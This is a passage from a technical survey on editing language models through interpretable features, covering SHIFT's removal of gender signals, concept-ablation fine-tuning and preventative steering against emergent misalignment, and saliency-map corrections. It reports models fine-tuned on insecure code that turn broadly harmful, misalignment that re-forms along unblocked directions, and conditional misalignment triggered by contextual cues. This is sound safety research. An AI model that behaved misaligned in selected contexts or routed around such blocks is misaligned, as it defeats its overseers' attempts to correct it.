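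Newer tools reduce the work of describing features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, show users text snippets that activate a feature and let them test their interpretation by typing in their own text. Dugan and colleagues have a language model describe each feature in at most 20 words, then check how well the model can predict the feature's strength in other texts from that description alone. They keep only the features that pass and train a simple classifier on them.

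This filter selects features that are easy to describe, even if they are irrelevant. The original detector scored an F1 of 0.98 on familiar data and 0.75 on the final, unfamiliar test set. A classifier restricted to its well-described features scored 0.97 and 0.75, so the filter had not removed whatever failed to generalise. The descriptions can also be too broad. A feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", while its description mentions only "Tom". In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions they examined were too broad to some degree.

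## Removing gender from an occupation classifier with sparse features

When a hidden feature in FIND responded to "his surgical expertise", people could not remove the information about gender and keep the information about surgery. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which splits a language model's feature vectors into thousands of narrower features before a person judges them. They also chose a harder task. Most of the surgeons in FIND's biographies were men but some were women, so the network could not predict every label from gender alone, as it could in the SHIFT experiment.

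### Two signals behind one label

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. On these biographies, a classifier that recognises professors gives the same answers as one that recognises men, so both have the same loss. Holding back part of the data for validation doesn't help, because gender predicts the label there too. Hyperparameter tuning can't solve the problem either, because no score on such data shows which setting is better.

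*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found that how much a classifier relies on gender or profession depends on the network and on details of the classifier's training. Classifiers trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those trained on activations from the larger Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Changing the batch size also shifted the balance.

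Marks and colleagues argue that such cases occur in practice, for instance when each class's examples come from a different source. They also mention language models trained on human approval, where behaviour that merely pleases the overseer may earn the same reward as desirable behaviour.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses to see what it had learned. It named the right profession for 61.9 per cent of them overall, but for only 24.4 per cent of the group it handled worst. When "professor" was counted as male and "nurse" as female, 87.4 per cent of its answers matched the person's gender.

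These scores also give the accuracy on each half of the test set. Let $P$ be the share of answers that match the profession and $G$ the share that match the gender. Let $a$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the accuracy on the other two groups, where gender misleads. An answer in those groups that is wrong about profession is right about gender, so

$$P = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}, \qquad a = P+G-\tfrac12, \qquad b = P-G+\tfrac12 .$$

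The original classifier's accuracy was 99.3 per cent on the kinds of people it had seen ($a$) and 24.5 per cent on the others ($b$). It predicted occupation from gender for about three-quarters of that second group.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a feature vector

The language model Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of 512 numbers at each layer. The classifier averages the second-to-last layer's vectors across a biography and computes a weighted sum of the 512 averages. Marks and colleagues trained only the classifier and left the language model unchanged.

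A sparse autoencoder rewrites one such vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature for this token, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The vector has 512 numbers and there are 32,768 directions, so many sums could produce it. Training selects among them by penalising both the size of the error and the sum of the strengths, which leaves most strengths at zero. In the model's main stream of vectors, about 50 to 110 features were active per token. Because each feature is rarely active, it tends to respond to something specific.

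Suppose vectors have two numbers and a female professor's biography gives $x = (3.3, 1.5)$. The autoencoder finds an "academia" feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and a "she or her" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. With $b = 0$, they add up to (3.2, 1.6) and leave an error of (0.1, −0.1). The classifier's score for "nurse" is −1 times the first number plus 2.5 times the second, or 0.45, and any score above zero means "nurse". Academia contributes −2 to this score, "she or her" contributes 2.8 and the error contributes −0.35. Ablating "she or her" removes its 2.8 but keeps the other two contributions, so the score falls to −2.35 and the classifier predicts "professor" with a probability of 0.91.

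### Finding the influential features

Marks and colleagues used 16 autoencoders at different places in the model, with about half a million features in all. That was too many to inspect by hand, so they first estimated how much each feature mattered to the classifier. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature's strength is set to zero. Measuring this directly requires running the model again for every feature. A faster method estimates the effect by multiplying the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature's strength by the change in strength. A single backward pass provides the derivatives for all features.

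This estimate can fail when the classifier is already confident. Suppose it gives a female nurse a "nurse" score of 6, of which 4 comes from the "she or her" feature. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.002. Without the feature, the score is 2 and the loss is 0.127, so the true effect is about 0.124. But the loss is nearly flat at a score of 6, so the derivative there predicts an effect of only 0.010. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the derivative over ten feature strengths between zero and the actual strength, which gives 0.149 in this example. They found that the single derivative underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers and that averaging made the estimates there much more accurate.

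Sixty-seven features exceeded the researchers' threshold. For each one, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. One feature responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they set it to zero. They kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In total, they judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero.

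### Results, and what retraining adds

The last column of the table is $b$, calculated from the published scores. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession | Worst group | Answers matching gender | Profession where gender misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 73.2 |
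| 55 features chosen by measured effect | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 | 93.6 |

Ablation produced most of the improvement but also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the classifier can no longer use gender to identify those groups. The rest occurred because the classifier, like FIND's, had relied on gender and given the useful features too little weight.

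Retraining the classifier on the same one-sided biographies, with the 55 features still off, corrects its weights. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas methods that block concepts during fine-tuning change both. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, nearly to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. Because gender still predicts occupation in these biographies, retraining could have taught the classifier to use any trace of gender left in the vectors. However, the share of answers matching gender fell from 54 to 52 per cent, so there was probably little usable gender information left.

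### How much the person contributed

Marks and colleagues compared their judgement with an automatic method that had access to the answers and ablated the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions in the balanced set. Profession accuracy was 88.5 per cent with either selection, but accuracy on the worst group was 76.0 per cent with the human selection and 62.9 per cent with the automatic one. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were "highly informative".

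The comparison is weaker than it looks because any two selections of 55 features out of 67 must share at least 43, and two random ones would share about 45 on average. In effect, the person picked 12 features to keep. Marks and colleagues report no run with 55 features ablated at random, which would show how much that choice mattered. They also set the automatic method to select 55 features to match the person's count.

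The figure of 62.9 per cent also conflicts with the other two in its row. If accuracy were 62.9 per cent in one of the two groups where gender is misleading, it would have to be above 105 per cent in the other for the two to average 84.2. With those averages, accuracy in the worst group must be at least about 68 per cent. If the worst-group figure is the misprint, the person's lead was at most about eight points.

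People still did as well as a method with access to balanced labels because they could understand the features. Raters, mostly machine-learning researchers, gave the influential features an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the influential neurons, the model's own individual components. Marks and colleagues could not tell what the neurons did and gave up judging them by hand. The neuron result in the table therefore comes from neurons chosen automatically using balanced labels, and it is far below SHIFT's. Fixing the number of neurons at 55 puts this method at a disadvantage, though, if gender is spread over more of them.

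The keyword method is a less laborious way to use human knowledge. The researchers wrote down 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a classifier whose only inputs are how closely a biography's vector resembles each word's. This requires knowing in advance what should count. SHIFT's main attraction is that it could reveal a signal nobody had thought of. But the experiment did not test this, because the people who judged the features had built the training set and knew that gender was the problem.

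### Was an autoencoder necessary?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task was too easy. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the embedding, the model's first layer, where each vector depends on a single token and not on its context, so these features did little more than detect particular words. Those ten mattered most. Ablating only them gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on profession and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 per cent when only the other 45 were ablated.

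The post also reports a simpler method, which deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies and trains a new classifier without an autoencoder. This classifier reached 93.7 per cent on profession and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but it read an earlier layer than SHIFT's. At SHIFT's layer, deletion gave only 86.5 per cent on profession, so the simpler method doesn't work equally well at every layer. Still, the result shows that anyone who already suspects gender can solve this task with a word list, much as a program could have applied FIND's stricter rule.

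The post calls for testing SHIFT on distinctions that no word list can capture, such as whether an answer is correct or merely flatters the reader. These would be much better tests of whether a person can recognise an unwanted signal from its features. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

### Versions that replace the person

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. If ablating the gender features improves the classifier a lot, the autoencoder has separated gender well from profession. Having a person read every feature would be too slow for a benchmark, so they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score how strongly each feature related to gender or to a profession.

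They adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. Its agreement with people was then moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It often missed connections that people saw, so the team counted even its weakest positive score as related. People labelled the examples and still choose the concepts, but nobody reviews the features for a new classifier.

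An even simpler version drops the language model and ablates the features that most influence a second classifier, trained to predict gender. Its scores correlated with those of the first version at 0.81. This version is convenient for ranking autoencoders but does not address the original problem, because someone must already have identified the unwanted signal and labelled examples of it.

A better autoencoder can also make the edit simpler. A newer type, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. A single TopK autoencoder gave 90 per cent accuracy on profession, compared with 88 per cent for the 16 older ones.

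In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained their autoencoders further on text similar to the task's biographies. They used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of this text from a large collection. The number of features active on the biographies then rose from 602 to 908. They report that worst-group accuracy without retraining the classifier rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent.

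In the specialised version, a program rather than a person ranked the features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, and the researchers chose how many to ablate by profession accuracy on development data. The baseline scores are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so part of the gain may come from the different way of choosing features. The reported worst-group accuracy of 88.5 per cent is also inconsistent with the other scores, which give an average accuracy of 86.8 per cent where gender misleads. The worst group cannot score above that average. After retraining, the specialised autoencoders were ahead by only half a point, 89.5 to 89.0.

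### CircuitLasso and larger models

The most recent comparison is in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CircuitLasso. This method finds influential features without estimating the effect of removing each one. It predicts the profession label from a weighted sum of a single layer's features, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most of them towards zero. The features with the largest weights are the candidates for removal. A person still identifies which of these relate to gender, and the program sets those to zero.

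CircuitLasso took 37 seconds of computing on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908. These times exclude the person's work. CircuitLasso selected only about a sixth fewer features than SHIFT, so it probably saves people little reading time.

Marks and colleagues had already added Gemma-2-2B in the 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The table shows Yin and colleagues' results for both Gemma models. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

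| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Similarity to keywords | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Probe on the same features | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
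| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

On Pythia, ablation alone accounted for 27 of the 31 points that SHIFT gained in profession accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, it accounted for 3 of 25, and the rest came from retraining. SHIFT hardly works on the larger models without retraining, though Marks and colleagues describe that step as optional.

It therefore matters what retraining would achieve with every feature left on. The probe in the table, a simple classifier trained on the same autoencoder features, might serve as that control. Yin and colleagues describe it as trained "with zero ablation to eliminate the irrelevant features". If "zero ablation" means no ablation, then most of the improvement on both models required no editing and no human judgement. If it means setting irrelevant features to zero, the probe is another edited classifier and cannot show what retraining alone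 achieves. The words "to eliminate the irrelevant features" suggest the second reading, but the paper leaves this unclear.

The first reading is possible, because Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers on Gemma-2-2B mostly learned profession without any edit. A clear test would be to train two classifiers with the same settings and the same one-sided labels, one with the gender features turned off and one with all features on.

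The keyword method also performs much better on the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, it matches the worst-group accuracy of CircuitLasso with retraining and does not require anyone to read features.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Even on the larger models, the task has only two professions and one unwanted signal, which is explicit in pronouns and names. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) suggests that success with gender may not carry over to other biases. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the features that most influenced the answers reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without harming the model's ability to recognise names. In tasks about education levels, ablating features chosen the same way increased the overall bias, and features chosen by their correlation with the attribute worked better.

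The error term may contain gender information that a person reading the features never sees. Marks and colleagues say it accounts for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the vectors, though their detailed figures go up to 17. SHIFT adds the error back after ablation, which avoids unnecessary damage to the model but lets through any gender information in the error. CircuitLasso avoids this problem by passing the feature strengths straight to the classifier, without rebuilding the vector.

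Muhamed and colleagues showed that missing features can seriously weaken SHIFT. When they cut the autoencoders to an eighth of their width, many features disappeared and more of each vector ended up in the error. SHIFT then reached only 48.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group, and 68.2 per cent of answers still matched gender. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 57.1 per cent, but the match with gender also rose slightly, to 68.8 per cent. The classifier still had gender information that no one could ablate, and using it did not conflict with the labels. Specialised training of the same narrow autoencoders recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing the worst group to 78.8 per cent before retraining and 88.5 per cent after it.

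Full-sized autoencoders miss features too. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same vectors from different starting weights find partly different features. They therefore combine several autoencoders, in one version by training each new one on the error left by the previous ones. They report that the combination removes spurious signals better than a single autoencoder does, but it also gives a human reviewer more features to read.

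## Blocking concepts while a language model is fine-tuned

SHIFT left the language model unchanged. Marks and Karvonen then joined a team that applied the same idea to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a narrower collection of text. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues presented a first version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), at a workshop. The fuller paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, followed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and named the method Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT). People choose concepts that the model should not use for a task, and the training program removes them from the feature vectors at every step.

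### A narrow lesson with broad effects

CAFT's main test is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Their training set paired 6,000 ordinary coding requests with code containing undisclosed security flaws. Some models fine-tuned on it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The models seem to have learned something about the intent behind the code as well as how to write it.

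The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The rate also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

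### Choosing what to block

Casademunt and colleagues find candidate directions in two ways. In the first, they fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's feature vectors from the new ones, and apply PCA to the differences to get the directions along which fine-tuning changed the model most. In the second, they rank a sparse autoencoder's features by several measures.

The researchers then read the passages with extreme values on each candidate direction and decided whether the direction represented something undesirable. For insecure code, some of the directions they chose responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. They drew these passages only from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts, so they didn't have to find an example of the harmful behaviour first. Automated descriptions saved time, but the researchers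 found them worse than human reading.

### Projection at every training step

CAFT projects out several directions at once. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span them, each feature vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - \sum_i (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i .$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ representing malicious intent and $h = (3, 1)$. Then $h \cdot v = 3$, and $h' = (3, 1) - 3\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, -0.8)$. The dot product of $h'$ and $v$ is zero, so the next layer receives no information about malicious intent.

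The projection also removes the part of the training signal along $v$ as the signal passes back to earlier layers. If the loss would fall fastest when $h'$ moves in the direction $(1, 2)$, the earlier layers receive $(1, 2) - 2\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.6, 0.8)$. If it would fall fastest along $v$ itself, they receive zero. The next layer can't learn to use $v$ either, because the update to a weight is proportional to its input, and the input along $v$ is zero.

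The model still has to fit the training text. Either an intention to harm or a narrow habit of leaving out safety checks would make the model more likely to write insecure code. Because the projection blocks the intention to harm, training can lower the loss only through the habit or through some other change that nobody foresaw. After fine-tuning, the researchers remove the projection and run the model normally.

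Measurements in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) support the idea that misalignment offers a shortcut. Shifting the feature vectors of Qwen2.5-32B along a misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the effect is not specific to insecure code.

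### Results on insecure code

The CAFT team reports results for two models in a forum post of the same title. Misalignment fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B with directions from PCA, and fell less with directions from sparse autoencoders. The ICML abstract reports only a tenfold reduction, achieved without changes to the training data.

CAFT's projection appears to do more than slow learning, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. The team also compared blocking the directions that researchers had chosen by reading with blocking random or top-ranked ones, a control that the SHIFT experiment lacked. The researchers' choices worked better, so human judgement contributed something here.

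*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists more detailed scores, all in percentages, for a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |

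These figures give an eightfold reduction, but ratios between such small rates are unstable. If each rate was calculated from 800 answers, as in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own tests, 0.5 per cent is four answers, and two fewer would have made the reduction sixteenfold.

The scores on the trained task also conflict with the ICML abstract's claim that CAFT does not degrade performance on the training distribution. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9 per cent of the time, so ordinary fine-tuning raised that rate by 54 percentage points and CAFT with PCA raised it by 45. The CAFT scores probably come from the original experiments and the others from a new run, which may explain part of the gap.

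### Two tasks with a misleading cue

In the other two tasks, a spurious signal predicts every training answer, as gender did in the SHIFT experiment. In the gender task, the model should choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, but in the training sentences, gender is also linked to profession. In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt contains two questions on different subjects, such as sport and grammar, with two sets of answers. The model should answer one question and ignore the other, but during training both lead to the same choice.

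The researchers tested the models on data that reversed the link. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models learned the wrong rule on the gender task and in most of the double-question settings. CAFT raised accuracy from near zero to near 100 per cent in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA on these tasks, perhaps because the model already represents subjects such as sport as concepts, whereas misalignment is a broad shift that shows up in the difference between two models.

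The workshop version, which used only sparse autoencoders, eliminated the gender correlation but succeeded in 10 of 16 double-question settings. CAFT failed, for example, on a pairing of a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers had difficulty finding features specific to only one of these concepts.

Such cases may be hard because the directions for the wanted and unwanted concepts overlap. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, projecting out the unwanted one leaves only $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or 44 per cent, of the wanted one's length. Researchers can instead choose a narrower direction that spares the wanted concept, but some of the unwanted one then remains available. People who disabled mixed features in FIND faced the same choice.

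### Adding the unwanted concept

Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on persona vectors, took what looks like the opposite approach. They averaged a model's feature vectors over responses that express a trait, such as being "evil", and subtracted the average over responses that do not. The result is a persona vector $v$. In preventative steering, the training program adds it to the feature vectors during fine-tuning,

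$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v,$$

and removes it afterwards. The setting $\epsilon$ controls the strength.

Adding a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it, as a simplified loss shows. Suppose the model's component along $v$ is $a = 0$, and harmful training text fits best when the component is 2, so the loss is $(a-2)^2$. Ordinary training pushes $a$ up to 2. If the program adds 3 to the component during training, the loss becomes $(a + 3 - 2)^2$, and training pushes $a$ down to −1. Once the added vector is removed, the model expresses less of the trait than it did before training.

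In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. The training signal from "evil" text increased the component along the persona vector without steering, but reduced that component with steering. On a scale from 0 to 100, scored by a language model, fine-tuning on strongly evil text brought the trait to 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. Steering also made an already evil model much less evil. The reversal explains only part of the defence, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed the component of the training signal along the vector.

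The method can also stop a model from learning harmless things. When the evil training text was all in capitals, the model fine-tuned without steering later wrote 99.4 per cent in capitals and the steered one 50.8 per cent. Steering strengths that almost eliminated the evil trait also blocked the capitals. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found a smaller side effect when they taught a model 1,000 recent facts, which normally made it more likely to invent others. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 93 per cent accuracy on the new facts. Preventative steering returned the rate of invented facts to its original level and kept accuracy at 79 per cent, while subtracting the vector after training reduced accuracy to 37 per cent.

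Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, obtained weaker results on three models when they steered a single layer. At the strongest setting, the hallucination trait, which ordinary fine-tuning had raised to about 90 per cent or more, remained at 70 to 95 per cent. The same steering changed the models' refusals far more, in ways that are not apparent from the vectors' names. On one test of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent, but steering against sycophancy raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent.

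### Why adding and removing can both work

A commenter on the CAFT post objected that zero is not a neutral value for a direction. Suppose the original model's typical component along a misalignment direction $v$ is −3. Projection sets this component to zero, which is equivalent to adding $3v$, so it steers towards misalignment, as preventative steering does. If the typical component is +3, projection steers away from misalignment.

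In reply, the CAFT team tested the method's two effects separately. One version changed the feature vectors without blocking the training signal, and the other blocked the training signal along the chosen directions without changing the vectors. In one of the two models, changing only the vectors worked almost as well as the full method, while blocking only the signal failed. In the other model, changing only the vectors had no effect, while blocking only the signal recovered most of the benefit.

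The team also tried steering by the average amount that the projection removes. Subtracting this amount, as the projection does, helped the first model, while adding it helped the second. They had to multiply the amount by three to five to get close to the full effect. This fits the commenter's suspicion that CAFT acted as preventative steering in the first model. In the second, it worked because the model could not learn along the blocked directions. The team could not explain why blocking only the signal had failed in the first model. Perhaps that model easily learned other misaligned directions instead.

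Steering in the wrong direction can worsen misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and subtracted the misalignment direction during training. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19 to 28 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model, while random directions caused no increase. The simplified loss predicts the increase, since subtracting 3 would make training push $a$ up to 5.

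Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction may be counterproductive when the training text is openly harmful. Their experiment supports this for subtraction but not for projection. Nadaf used projection on a model learning from openly bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero.

### Replications and variants

Drake and Eberstadt also repeated CAFT's projection while fine-tuning on insecure code, using a single direction derived from misaligned answers. When they projected out this direction, 2.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent with a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code, though slightly less often (8.0 against 10.4 per cent). The reduction in misaligned answers held in three training runs but was smaller than the CAFT team's.

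Nadaf's projection prevented broad misalignment completely but had a much larger side effect. The model's adherence to the narrow task, giving bad advice in one field, fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may have prevented broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning the narrow task at all, though the two measures are not independent because both come from the same alignment score. Using a random set of directions instead left misalignment at 27.5 per cent.

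Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a projection. They selected 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. If $z_k$ is a feature's strength during fine-tuning and $z_k^0$ its strength in the original model, the penalty for a feature that promotes misalignment is

$$\max(z_k - z_k^0,\, 0)^2 .$$

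The penalty applies only when the feature rises above its original strength. For features that fine-tuning weakens as misalignment grows, it applies only when they fall below their original strength. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to give bad financial advice, the penalty reduced misaligned answers from 38 to 3 per cent without reducing the bad financial advice. For this result, the researchers froze all layers after the one with the penalty. Across six subjects, the method balanced safety and performance on the trained task better than preventative steering did.

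Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked changes to the weights and left the feature vectors alone. They fine-tuned once, found the dominant pattern in each layer's weight change, and then fine-tuned again from the start with that pattern removed from every update. After three epochs on insecure code, no answers were misaligned and the task score was 92.3 per cent, both better than CAFT's results. A similar block by Nadaf barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the block and 26.7 without it. This is probably because Nadaf took the directions to block from the original model's feature vectors, and they overlapped with the relevant weight changes only about as much as expected by chance.

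These variants also reduce the person's role. Ustaomeroglu and Qu let a program choose features by their effects, which requires a misaligned model and prompts that expose its misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues need neither, but they assume that the unwanted pattern dominates the weight change and that the task is too varied to dominate it. If the task did dominate, the program would block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the patterns and judge whether to remove them.

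Choosing directions automatically worked less well with projection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a version of CAFT that took its directions from the weight change. When a small model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, this version cut misaligned answers from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit increased the probability of right-leaning answers to other political questions by 13.7 points. The increase was 12.3 points with this version of CAFT and 6.1 points when the weight changes were blocked.

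### Whether the blocked concept returns

Removing the block does not by itself bring misalignment back. The CAFT team and Drake and Eberstadt tested their models without the projection, and misalignment remained lower.

Longer training is a greater threat to the block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment gradually returned over further epochs, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the block. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the feature vectors at the penalised layer with the original model's while the model wrote its answers. The signal behind the misalignment therefore still passed through that layer, but along directions outside the 20 penalised features. A new search of the layer found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment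 lower.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way when they blocked weight changes along a direction found from labelled answers. It was 0.6 per cent after one epoch and 3.3 per cent after two, close to the 4.0 per cent of ordinary fine-tuning. When they instead blocked the dominant patterns from the weight change, misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs. Neither experiment used CAFT's projection, but the CAFT team acknowledges that a model may learn to get around that too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this tendency to stop a model's refusal of harmful requests from depending on a single direction. Its training procedure projects out every direction through which the model has learned to refuse, so that the model develops another.

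Edits after fine-tuning seem less durable than blocks during it. Nadaf removed the misalignment directions from a finished model's weights, but the same small amount of steering as before still brought misalignment back. About 97 per cent of the structure behind it had re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined five steered models that were later trained on other data. The changes that built the steering into the weights persisted, even in runs where the old behaviour came back. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore cannot replace retesting the model's behaviour.

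A model can also score low for misalignment on general questions yet be misaligned in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but gave some when a prompt contained cues resembling the harmful training data. A suitable test for a CAFT model that has learned to write insecure code would be to ask the same general questions in prompts that look like coding tasks.

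## When human corrections do not improve the network

The SHIFT and CAFT papers tested their edits on data in which the unwanted signal pointed to the wrong answer. People who use an editing tool can often judge an edit only by a picture, such as a plot with tidier clusters, and by scores on data they already have. In several experiments, the picture or those scores improved but the network did no better on new data.

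### Correcting a saliency map

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects a classifier's answer. The simplest kind takes the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel and highlights the pixels with large derivatives. Suppose a classifier scores a chest X-ray for illness by adding twice the brightness of a lung pixel to three times the brightness of a shoulder pixel. The map shows 2 at the lung and 3 at the shoulder, and a doctor would object that the shoulder is irrelevant.

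Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether correcting such maps makes networks work better on new images. They presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. Each training image came with a mask that marked the relevant region $M$. Two of their methods penalise large derivatives outside it, roughly as follows:

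$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i \notin M} \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is a pixel and $s$ is a number computed from the network's outputs. In the example the penalty is 9λ, and training reduces it by shrinking the weight on the shoulder. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method from 2017, uses the sum of the classes' log-probabilities as $s$. GradMask uses the difference between the two classes' scores.

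Two other methods work on the feature vectors. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the distance between the feature vectors of the shuffled and original images. This is an edit loss like those in the tools for moving points, except that a mask sets the target. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two kinds of feature vector apart, and trains the classifier to produce vectors that the second network can't distinguish. As a control, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on shuffled images only and tested it on unshuffled ones.

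### Crosses, hearts and lungs

Viviano and colleagues built three tasks in which a spurious signal predicts the label during training but mostly or always indicates the wrong label in the test data.

- In artificial images, the network has to tell one cross from two. A small box in a bottom corner gives away the answer during training, and the corners are swapped in the test.
- In chest X-rays from two collections, the network has to recognise enlarged hearts. One collection supplied 90 per cent of the ill patients in training but 10 per cent in the test. The mask was a simple circle that excluded the edges of the image.
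- In a third set of X-rays, the network has to recognise pneumonia, and the spurious signal is whether the rays passed through the patient from the front or the back. Only in this task had experts marked the relevant regions, by drawing boxes.

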